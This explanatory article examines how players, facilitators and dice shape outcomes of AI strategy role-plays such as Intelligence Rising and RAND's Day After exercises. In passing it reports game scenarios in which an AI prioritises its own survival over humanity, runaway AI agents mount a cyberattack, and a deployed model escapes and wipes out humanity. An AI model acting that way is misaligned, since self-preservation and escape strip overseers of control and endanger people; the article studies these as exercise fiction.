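# How players, facilitators and chance shape the outcomes of AI strategy role-play exercises

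## What AI strategy role-plays are and why their outcomes differ

An AI strategy role-play is a session in which people act as governments, AI companies and other powerful organisations and decide, over a few hours, what to do as AI advances quickly. Organisers also call it a tabletop exercise or, loosely, a wargame, because the method descends from Prussian military games of the late eighteenth century. A run is one complete playing of a scenario by one group. Some runs end with a treaty between the United States and China, some with a war, and some with an AI system that nobody controls. Commentators often cite these endings as signs that real leaders would race or cooperate. How strongly an ending supports such a claim depends on whether the same scenario would have ended the same way with different players, a different facilitator or different dice rolls.

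Three series of exercises have a substantial public record. Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived, has players act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies over a decade or more of simulated time. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of "Day After" exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, built a month-by-month game about what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI labs now stage their own war games.

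### How a session goes

At the start of a run, each player takes a role. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an eight-player version of Intelligence Rising with a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each player reads a role brief, which sets out whom they represent and what that actor wants. The facilitator, who presents the scenario and leads the session, asks players to pursue those aims within real-world limits but not too timidly. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

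The game then runs for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The players bargain with one another and devise their own actions, some public and some secret, instead of picking from a menu. In past runs they have taxed technology companies or broken them up, lured scientists abroad, stolen research and meddled in public debate. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the later, more structured version, which allows each team two such free-form actions a turn and some research effort to spread across a chart of technologies. Every team commits to its choices before it learns what the others have done.

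Someone then has to decide the results of the players' actions, a step known as adjudication. For example, if the Chinese team secretly orders hackers to copy Alphabet's best model, the facilitator weighs the two sides' cyber strength, may roll dice, and privately tells the Chinese players what they got. The facilitator then opens the next turn with a "world update" for everyone. Players make their next decisions in the resulting situation, so an early ruling can still affect the end of the exercise.

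Intelligence Rising typically continues until a team builds radically transformative AI, the game's term for systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe. In the debrief that follows, the facilitator reveals what stayed hidden during the game, and players say how well their actor did and which rulings they dispute. Avin and colleagues value this debrief partly as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

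Other series use different formats. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the AI Futures Project game, in which a half-hour turn covers one to three months and the facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world. A RAND exercise lasts two hours and has no opposing team. It has two turns, which the organisers write in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports runs in which the players sat as one committee of the US National Security Council, chaired by the facilitator as National Security Advisor. The exercise ends when the players advise the president, before anyone works out whether the advice would have succeeded.

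### What the sessions are for

Organisers run these sessions to teach, to explore or, much less often, to test a hypothesis. CSER's page *Intelligence Rising* puts teaching first, listing the game's aims as making the risks of advanced AI feel plausible, passing on lessons from AI governance research, and studying how players think. RAND runs its exercises mainly to explore. Girven writes that their goal is preparedness rather than prediction. They are meant to find out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need.

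Role-plays used for teaching or for exploring possibilities don't need to turn out the same way each time. A class can learn as much from a session that collapses in the third turn as from one that reaches a treaty, and a researcher looking for new possibilities benefits when a run turns out differently from earlier ones. But to test a hypothesis, such as whether officials cooperate more than students, a researcher has to compare runs with officials to runs with students that are otherwise alike.

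Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, explain that an experimental wargame requires randomly assigning players to conditions, changing one thing at a time, and running the game enough times for statistical analysis. They note that organisers almost never repeat an ordinary policy wargame with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, and that human adjudication rules out an exact replay anyway. Their own game, SIGNAL, has three fictional nuclear-armed countries and defined costs and effects for each move. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* used no adjudication, and each of its 115 teams (580 players) worked through two moves of a one-sided crisis. Both designs give up some realism, since SIGNAL's players don't represent real countries and Schneider's teams don't face a rival's response. *Getting the Most out of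 Your Wargame*, in War on the Rocks, advises using wargames to learn rather than to prove things, which seems right for most other games.

### Where differences between runs come from

Suppose an organiser runs an AI scenario twice, and one run ends in a treaty and the other in a war. At least seven things could explain the difference: the version of the scenario, its framing, the player pool, the individual players, the facilitator, the dice, and how the players influence one another.

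Designers revise their exercises, so two runs under one name can be different games. Intelligence Rising has had five versions, from free-form play for large groups to a board game, and CSER says that moving to written rules made sessions more consistent. According to the Montréal announcement, the AI Futures Project game opens in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. According to Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, superhuman AI had arrived by the end of 2027 in the original forecast. Framing (the wording, stated goals, options and starting situation) can change even when the rules stay the same. The designers of Intelligence Rising at one point wrote explicit victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses, which gave players a new reason to count some endings as wins.

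The player pool is the population the players come from, such as students, safety researchers, serving officials or company staff. Pools differ in what people know and in their priors, the beliefs they already hold about how dangerous AI is or how much being first matters. Avin and colleagues found agreements easier to reach when players leaned towards pro-social strategies. They also found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about but knew much less about what the head of an AI lab cares about. Players who don't know will probably rely on their own opinions instead. Individuals also vary within a pool. One stubborn person playing the president can greatly change the outcome of a run, and if students and officials each play only one run, that person's effect can't be distinguished from a difference between the two pools.

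Avin and colleagues write that the results of free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", the facilitator's own picture of how technology and politics work. Rules reduce this influence but don't remove it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their facilitators varied in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system, and they accept that this makes the games less comparable. Both rulings directly affect who wins a race and whether anyone survives it. In a comment under *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a player who had tried two such games regretted that the game master had time only for quick, improvised calls.

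A dice roll early in a role-play can shape everything that follows, while a safety roll in the last minute affects only the ending. Adler, who played the AI in an AI Futures Project session, rolled at the start to determine the AI's values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival above what was right for humanity, and every later decision in that run was made in a world with that AI in it.

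Two runs with the same players and facilitator could still end differently because of a chance remark in the first negotiation, since early moves shape later ones. Avin and colleagues saw cooperation come more easily when it began early and kept growing. Players in a run also influence one another, hear the same speeches and are bound by the same rulings, so a run with twelve players normally counts as one observation rather than twelve.

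When two of these causes change together, nobody can tell their effects apart, a problem statisticians call confounding. In a hypothetical example, Anna runs a scenario with students and it ends in war, while Ben runs the same scenario with officials and it ends in a lasting treaty.

| | Anna facilitates | Ben facilitates |
|---|---|---|
| Students play | War | No run |
| Officials play | No run | Treaty holds |

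We can't conclude from the table that officials are more careful, because differences between facilitators and luck could produce the same results. Suppose both groups did exactly the same thing and signed the same treaty. Anna thinks such treaties are fragile, so she lets this one survive only on a roll of five or six, and otherwise war breaks out. Ben lets it survive on a three or higher. The treaty then fails under Anna two times in three and holds under Ben two times in three, so the pattern in the table would appear in four out of nine such pairs of runs (2/3 × 2/3), even with no difference between the players. Running the two combinations of players and facilitator missing from the table would begin to separate the players' effect from the facilitators'. Each combination needs several runs, because with one roll in each, luck could still produce any pattern.

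Smith and colleagues describe four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a cyberattack turns out to be the work of runaway AI agents. Twelve of the fourteen players in the first run were analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government principals and staff. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the available courses of action between runs. These changes in players and materials do no harm if the aim is to collect ideas, but a difference between the first run and the fourth could not be attributed to any one of them.

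### Themes, decisions and endings

The results of a run include its themes, decisions and ending, and two runs can be alike in one of these but differ in another. Themes are the subjects and behaviours that come up, such as spying or mistrust. Decisions are the choices players make during the run, such as whether to race or pause. The ending is the state of the world when play stops, such as agreement, war or disaster.

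Players can discuss the same questions and still favour different decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND scenario about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Common questions came up in the discussions, but players who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up or countering Chinese progress, while those who worried about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. In Intelligence Rising, games can diverge later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw states use their companies to race each other in most games, but dice nearly always decided how those races ended for humanity. Runs can also end alike only because of the rules. If any roll below six dooms the world, most runs end in disaster whatever the players did.

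Groups may raise the same themes in large part because the scenario's writers put them there. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through the same cyber crisis and found that the same issues dominated all three discussions. These included how to handle a national AI champion and how to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download. The scenario had introduced both problems. Its first turn centred on a government-backed model that criminals were exploiting, and its second added a downloadable competitor. The shared focus on these problems does not show that the three groups chose the same remedies.

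A claim that role-plays "keep going the same way" means little unless the person making it specifies whether themes, decisions or endings were the same, and how they coded hours of talk (sorted it into categories). Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that arose in at least one free-form game, so a topic could make the list without ever recurring. For later games, the facilitator has a form for ranking the presence of eleven themes, while RAND's analysts work from notetakers' records. In both cases the coders know the exercise well and some of them designed it, and a category as broad as "mistrust" will fit almost any negotiation. A stricter procedure would fix the categories before the first run and have two people code each record separately, without knowing who had played.

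Racing means choosing to speed up AI development, or to put off safety work, to stay ahead of a rival. In a game where teams allocate research effort every turn, an observer can easily see the choice, but the motive is harder to identify. In almost all the games that Avin and colleagues ran, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved risky. Some of that was surely racing, and some may have been curiosity about what lay at the end of the technology chart. To tell the two apart, an observer needs players to state their reasons, or at least to shift their effort after news of a rival's progress.

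Cooperation means choosing shared limits, joint safety work or an agreement with a rival, and then keeping to that choice. After teams in Intelligence Rising sign an AI treaty, the facilitator can ask each team in secret whether it complies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that usually at least one team with significant research resources defects. An observer would therefore record cooperation if they coded the outcome at the signing, but a broken agreement if they waited for the secret answers. A usable code also has to name the pair of actors and the turn as well as the run, because American companies that pool their work with Washington to beat China are helping an ally and racing an opponent in the same turn.

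## Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising, as its facilitators report them

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play. The core rules barely changed, so the games come closer than most AI role-plays to repeated runs of one scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in the journal *Futures* that companies repeatedly raced each other, players repeatedly deceived one another, and no team that could deploy a transformative AI system held it back over imminent safety concerns. Some of this behavior follows from the rules, and some may reflect how people think about AI.

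### How a team wins or loses

Two of the four teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each team has scores for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), cyber power and budget. Under the rules in Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players, a team can win by keeping one of these scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

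Teams develop AI by moving up a technology "tree", where each advance unlocks later ones. It has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns to act in complicated environments. The fourth and highest level leads either to AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or to "comprehensive AI services", a wide set of specialised systems. Earlier advances also bring benefits. For example, a first-level language model adds a unit of research talent, and an automated propaganda tool adds a point of soft power. AI applications can also create "concerns", harmful side effects that make the world less stable unless somebody deals with them.

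A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years. Each team takes two actions, one of which may be secret, and must assign all of its researchers to projects. The facilitator then resolves the actions with six-sided dice, counting a five or a six as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice produce at least one success about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), so the number of dice a team rolls can matter as much as the quality of its plan.

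Facilitators treat teams differently. When the American government's players try to nationalise a company, facilitators ask for extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Another roll decides the American election every second turn, adjusted for factors such as unrest and the economy.

At the end, each team that has built a transformative system rolls separately for its safety, and the final story goes badly if even one system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding a bad ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that more than one team often builds one on the final turn, which makes a bad ending more likely however careful each team has been. They typically roll even when a treaty has slowed development and nobody has tried to break it.

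### How the facilitators turned their memories into findings

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the players, any changes to the format and the main events, but this was done for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitators also wrote a report for the client. For many of the remaining games they had to rely largely on memory, in some cases nearly four years later.

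Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't facilitated, led the exercise to collect the facilitators' recollections. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's own views. The three facilitators then met and sorted their answers into groups. They sorted the answers about recurring storylines and behaviours into twelve groups, including espionage, races between companies and division into national blocs.

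Writing the lists separately was sensible, because a pattern that three people recall without prompting has more support than one that emerges in conversation. But the published clusters don't show how many of the three had listed each pattern, and the article uses phrases such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority" instead of counts. It also doesn't give the number of games that ended in a treaty, a war or a catastrophe, so readers can't use it to calculate the between-run variance (how much the outcome differs from one run to the next). The 17 forms might allow a rough estimate, since they include the theme rankings and an account of each game's ending.

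The article largely repeats an October 2024 preprint but omits its summary, which is blunter in places. In that summary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that races often produce national blocs, with the loser using military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. In the body of both versions, the runner-up attacks in "quite a few" games, and the example is a cyber operation. The journal version's wording is safer to cite. The preprint lists Gruetzemacher alone as having conceived the research, while the journal version lists all three facilitators.

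### Who played

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom work on AI risk. Each of these games had between 20 and 60 players, who didn't know one another beforehand. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games, usually with 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list every game with its facilitators, so readers can count who ran which games for whom.

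| Type of group | Games | Avin alone | Fox alone | Gruetzemacher alone | Two or three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-academic training | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Conference | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| AI company | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Academic group | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
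| Insurance company | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Both versions of the text give 22 paid and 17 unpaid games among the 38, which adds up to 39. According to the same list, clients paid for 22 games, but one of these was a conference game in the United States in March 2023, which isn't counted in the 38. The 38 therefore consist of 21 paid and 17 unpaid games.

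Player pool and facilitator overlap, as in the example of Anna and Ben. James Fox took part in running every university course, and Shahar Avin ran both insurance games alone, so any difference in behaviour between the course students and the insurers could have come from the facilitators rather than the players. Think tanks and student groups offer a better comparison, because each facilitator ran at least one game of each type alone, but that leaves one to three games for each combination of facilitator and group type.

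Most of the players knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and in 14 more at least a couple of players belonged to one of these groups. At least 39 of the 43 games therefore included players with some expert knowledge. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, which kept it within circles already interested in AI risk. The early test players were also a select group, since CSER's old recruiting page mentioned knowledge of AI, international relations or role-playing games as an advantage.

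The record doesn't list government as a type of group. Officials may have played in one of the three "other" games or as guests of a think tank, but no set of games in the record can be identified as played by serving officials. No game took place in China. Of the 35 games held in person or with a stated location, 21 were in the UK, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore. The facilitators' accounts of how "China" behaved therefore mostly reflect how Americans and Europeans imagine it.

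### What kept happening

When all research was public, a race "almost always" developed between the technology companies. Companies recruited each other's researchers and focused on projects that would speed up later research. They also spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but then ignored it until late in the game or tried to get governments to pay for it.

Teams grouped themselves by country. The Chinese government and company players spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to work together. The American government players tended to spend the early turns trying to win over the American companies. Those companies usually sided with their government in the end, but they acted without its knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did with theirs.

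In most games, players privately used underhand tactics that they criticised in public. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. A team could lead the race for several turns and then discover that a rival had been copying its work.

In the most quoted finding, no team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy the choice of waiting in almost all games. Zero delays in 43 games is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and some games may never have reached this choice. The facilitators also report that pausing development before AGI or comprehensive AI services often prevented a catastrophe. So some groups did stop, but earlier, when they had no finished system to give up. That difference in timing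 seems more useful for designing policy than the finding that no team waited at the end.

In almost every game, at least one team promoted safety, though sometimes only from halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these players may have been following their personal beliefs or looking for an easy way to gain soft power. Such a team often helped, but didn't guarantee a good ending.

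### What changed from game to game

The facilitators list international agreements among their key recurring themes, but report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. Players can discuss a treaty in every game and still rarely sign one. Races often led to negotiations in the final turns, but these usually failed for lack of time.

Games also differed in how far governments took control of companies. States competed directly in a large minority of games, and this often required nationalisation or a close public–private partnership. Full nationalisation was more common in China than in the United States, where it came late and often took the form of a partnership in which the company kept the final say over deployment.

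Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, came up often. In around a third of the most recent games, Chinese players used military force to seize the island's chip factories. In some other games they blockaded exports, and in others military power played little part before the end. Losing the factories slowed American companies considerably but didn't stop AI progress, and the facilitators don't regard Taiwan as decisive. A few games involved nuclear weapons.

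The person playing the American president could also change a game. When a Republican succeeded a Democrat, the new administration usually abandoned earlier agreements, but how far it went depended on how the players portrayed the president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret this variety as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do, though it may equally show how much a game depends on one person's acting. They also note that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

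Endings also varied, but the authors give no counts, so it is hard to say by how much. They report better results when governments coordinated, and say a "handful" of games left them optimistic. Because dice settled nearly all the races, two games with identical decisions could have ended in opposite ways.

### What players brought with them

Players with a technical background often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. These are the facilitators' impressions, and the authors don't say whether the two groups also differed in how often they raced or cooperated. Teams of engineers and lawyers might both race, the engineers through research and the lawyers through subsidies.

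Many players, most of them from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The authors add that confidence may have little to do with accuracy. This makes it harder to interpret one of their more surprising observations, that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and often as more predictable. The portrayal could be a fair reading of Chinese policy, or it could come from players who know little about Chinese politics and fall back on a picture of a calm, unified state. The rules support that picture by putting fewer obstacles in the way of Chinese nationalisation.

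Over the four years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk, and games moved sooner to the harder problems of races and coordination. Early turns had often focused on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Players' greater knowledge could have caused this shift, but so could improvements in real AI systems, the facilitators' growing experience, or the way of tracking computing power that they added after a participant asked for one.

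### What the rules could produce by themselves

A team in Intelligence Rising must assign all its researchers every turn, and advances along the tree raise the scores by which it can win, so observers should expect technology companies to push ahead even if the players have no strong views about AI. Players still have a choice, because the tree includes safety projects and an unsafe system makes everyone lose. We therefore learn more about the players from how they divide their researchers between capability and safety than from the fact that research continues.

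The formal victory conditions can't be the whole explanation, because the players Avin and colleagues observed were already pushing research ahead before those conditions existed. But that earlier version also had a technology tree, with researchers to assign each turn. A game that let teams leave researchers idle, or move them to unrelated work without penalty, would better test whether players want to race.

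The refusal to delay is harder to interpret. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent both have a system ready on the last turn, each with an even chance of being safe, and Alphabet's players expect Tencent to deploy regardless. If Alphabet waits, the world survives half the time, but Alphabet doesn't win by building the technology. If Alphabet deploys too, both systems have to be safe, which happens a quarter of the time, and then Alphabet wins. Players who want to win will therefore deploy, while players who care most about survival will wait. A team that waits when the session is about to end also has no later turn in which to use its system, whereas a real company can usually deploy the next month.

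Gruetzemacher and colleagues find the result striking because so many players knew about AI safety, and their beliefs should have made them more cautious if they had any influence. That is a good argument against ignorance as the cause, but these players were also acting a part. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may well play the head of one as a reckless executive. The authors report that players generally made the companies less responsible than either government, which fits this explanation. A researcher could test it by asking players in the debrief whether they had done what they themselves would do or what they thought the company would do.

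The choice of roles is another obvious source of national blocs. Each country has a government and usually one company, and a company needs an ally. In the earlier eight-player version, Avin and colleagues saw a wider range of alliances, including some between the two governments and others between the heads of rival labs. In the later game, each team of two or three people shares a single set of scores, so the head of a lab has less reason to side with a counterpart abroad. Still, the Chinese teams sat together without anyone telling them to, presumably because players already believed that China's government and companies act together.

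The rules give every team an opportunity to deceive in every turn, but don't require anyone to take it. They also make theft attractive, because a team that is behind in research can turn its cyber power into progress. The frequency of both suggests that players take such chances when the game offers them. We can't infer from it how often real governments or companies would do the same, because players don't risk prison if a theft fails.

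Governments react slowly partly because of how the game is designed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Two actions in a two-year turn amount to one major policy a year, while AI can go from early language models to AGI within four to six rounds. The designers made progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would feel that change could come sooner than expected, and so that it would happen while world politics was still recognisable. Avin and colleagues had called the fast timeline a limitation and said they pointed it out in every debrief. A slower game would leave more time for treaties, which the authors believe need years of trust.

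### The same three people throughout

Avin, Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, ran it, ruled on the players' actions, recalled the results and wrote them up. They disclose several possible sources of bias. They say they pushed stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly", and that they regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections aren't independent. They are similar in age, gender and academic ties, and existing facilitators recruit new ones through their own networks. They also received a fixed fee for paid games, though they often waived it.

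After years of running the game, the facilitators worry more about a war over AI and are more willing to accept China "winning" the race if Western countries keep their autonomy. But they themselves decided which attacks succeeded, how unstable the world became and how easily China could take over a company. If a facilitator thinks a chip blockade makes war likely, blockades will tend to lead to war in that facilitator's games, and seeing this happen twenty times gives the facilitator no new evidence about blockades.

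In a later game in Paris, for example, Gruetzemacher moderated 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025). An hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and he told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. He later warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time because nobody was spending anything on safety, but added that the world might stand a chance if the teams worked together.

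The players kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped and wiped out humanity. The moderator seems to have encouraged cooperation, so his words don't easily explain why they raced. His assumptions do more to explain the ending. *TIME* says the expectation that powerful AI will come soon and will probably be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong, so the game's designers had little reason to make disaster rare.

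The facilitators support their findings mainly by pointing to the players and the structure of the game. They argue that having experts in the room made actions and stories more realistic. They justify the small number of teams by saying that few organisations control advanced AI, and that in early experiments teams without such control hardly affected the outcome. They also report that the technology tree, designed in 2020, approximated AI progress up to 2024 surprisingly well.

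The record of the technology tree supports the speed of the game, which critics might otherwise have dismissed as science fiction, but it doesn't show whether presidents or executives would respond as the players did. The experiments with other teams are weaker evidence, because in free-form games the facilitator decided what those teams could achieve. Experts may know which actions are possible, but a group drawn largely from people interested in AI risk may also share one view of how the future will go. The earlier paper isn't an independent check, because the same three people wrote it.

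### What players and new facilitators could add

Players' own accounts would help separate what they did from what facilitators remember. CSER says it has surveyed players before and after exercises and observed them during play. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and the three facilitators, *Assessing the effectiveness of immersive scenario role-play to explore possible futures in artificial intelligence*. It had still not appeared when the journal article came out in 2025. It is mainly about how the game affects players. But if the surveys asked about AI risk before play and researchers could link the answers to each player's decisions, they could also test whether people who fear AI more race less.

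The number of facilitators has been growing since 2023, and the authors hope to publish lessons from the newcomers. They would also like other teams to build and run their own scenarios, so that people can compare the results. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" of options for governing AI, and the authors left games with that feature out of their study. The newer games may therefore not be directly comparable with the 43. If players in those games sign more treaties, the cause could be the new facilitator or the policy tree.

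Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising, has also taken up other subjects. It presents Science 2030, a simulation about AI in scientific research, with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to *Decision-Making at the Edge*, an undated SXSW London event listing. To check the findings from the 43 games directly, a new facilitator could run the old rules for several similar groups while someone else records the decisions.

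## RAND's repeated scenarios with officials and analysts

RAND's "Day After" exercises avoid two weaknesses of the Intelligence Rising record. Notetakers write down the discussion as it happens, and nobody rolls dice or rules on whether a player's plan worked. RAND has also repeated several scenarios with different groups, some including serving officials. But each run ends in advice to a leader rather than in a race or a treaty, and RAND has published that advice mostly as lists of shared themes.

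### A committee meeting in two turns

In the format Smith and colleagues describe, 10 to 16 people play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where cabinet members decide what to recommend to the president. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, using public information and invented intelligence reports, and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means and which "courses of action" to recommend. The organisers write these options in advance and present them as the work of the players' staffs.

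In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. The players hear a new briefing, discuss it, and look back at their first answers. The organisers write this briefing in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the group recommended in the first turn. A committee that wanted to strike China would hear the same news as one that wanted to telephone Beijing. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, dice and rulings therefore can't explain why two runs went differently, but players also face no consequences in the game for a reckless recommendation.

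The facilitator still has some influence, because whoever chairs the meeting chooses which disagreements to pursue and when to move on. Smith and colleagues don't say whether the same person chaired all their runs. The prepared options matter too, since a group with less than an hour for each turn will probably start from them. If they included three ways to slow China down and only one way to negotiate, the discussion would lean towards slowing China down.

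RAND asks for only light role-play. Players represent their assigned department's interests, but they may depart from them and needn't imitate any real official. They have no scores or victory conditions. Their own beliefs therefore probably matter more than in Intelligence Rising, which makes these exercises a good place to look for the effect of priors.

The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is as it is today. The starting situation therefore depends on when the game is played. A group in spring 2026 pictured different AI systems and politics from a group in spring 2025, even if both read the same text.

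The method is much older than the interest in AGI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before turning to cyber conflict in the 1990s. Its researchers were already revising scenarios between runs in 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a war between Iran and the United States that they ran six times between January and June that year, "in evolving versions", refining their concepts each time.

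### Who gets a seat

To find players for Robot Insurgency, the scenario about runaway AI agents, Smith and colleagues started with officials whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. They then added people from agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, policymakers who had worked on AI out of interest, and people recommended by the first invitees or by RAND's own AI experts.

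The serving officials came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce. Most were civil servants, with some political appointees and several military officials. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations. The analysts came from RAND, universities and think tanks, and RAND chose them for their knowledge of AI and AI policy.

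This recruitment gives RAND runs with people who have sat in such meetings, which Intelligence Rising can't document. But the players aren't a cross-section of the government, because invitees tend to recommend people they know and respect, and an official who finds the idea of AGI silly is less likely to spend two hours on it. RAND also scheduled runs for dates when it could count on at least ten people from varied backgrounds, so who played together depended partly on availability.

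The four groups were very different from one another:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals (top officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
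| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Officials made up 17 of the 50 players, but 11 of them were in the fourth run. The first three runs had six officials among 39 players, and nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. Researchers therefore filled most of the cabinet seats in most of the runs. The report's text describes two groups with current or former principals and two that mixed former principals with analysts, but its table shows no principals in the third group.

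### Two Moonshots and the case for racing

Of RAND's published scenarios, Two Moonshots is the most directly relevant to racing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies tell the committee that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and it asks the US government for direct support.

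Players first had to decide how much of this to believe, because China's timetable rested on technical assumptions that might be wrong and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all speed up American development, but they are also natural answers to a question about bottlenecks, so we can't infer from their popularity alone how many players wanted a race.

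Players disagreed more sharply over what would happen if China built AGI first. Part of the disagreement was about whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. If the first country to build AGI could use it to improve its AI faster than anyone else could catch up, a lead of a few months might settle the balance of power for decades. Being first would be worth much less if a rival could build its own version within a year. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this affected how seriously they took measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Those who expected a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

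Players also differed in how they weighed falling behind China against threats to humanity. Worry about falling behind led them to recommend speeding up American progress or countering China's. Worry about threats to humanity made them willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente, an understanding between rivals short of an alliance.

People can disagree in this way even if they agree on all the facts. For example, two players might both think that a sprint would reduce the chance of China getting AGI first by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of losing control of an American AGI by five points. The sprint then makes sense only to someone who thinks losing control is less than four times as bad as China getting AGI first (0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4). A player who thinks it is twice as bad will vote to speed up, while one who thinks it is a hundred times as bad will want to talk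 to Beijing. Better intelligence would not resolve their disagreement, though it might well settle an argument about first-mover advantage. The players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess first-mover advantage quickly.

The third belief was about how long the government had to act. Predd and colleagues report that players' recommendations depended on this belief, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some people define AGI as AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, while others stress its ability to become superhuman rapidly. A player using the first definition could reasonably think the government had months to test the company's system and consult allies. A player using the second might think it had only days, which would leave little time for the usual round of meetings between departments.

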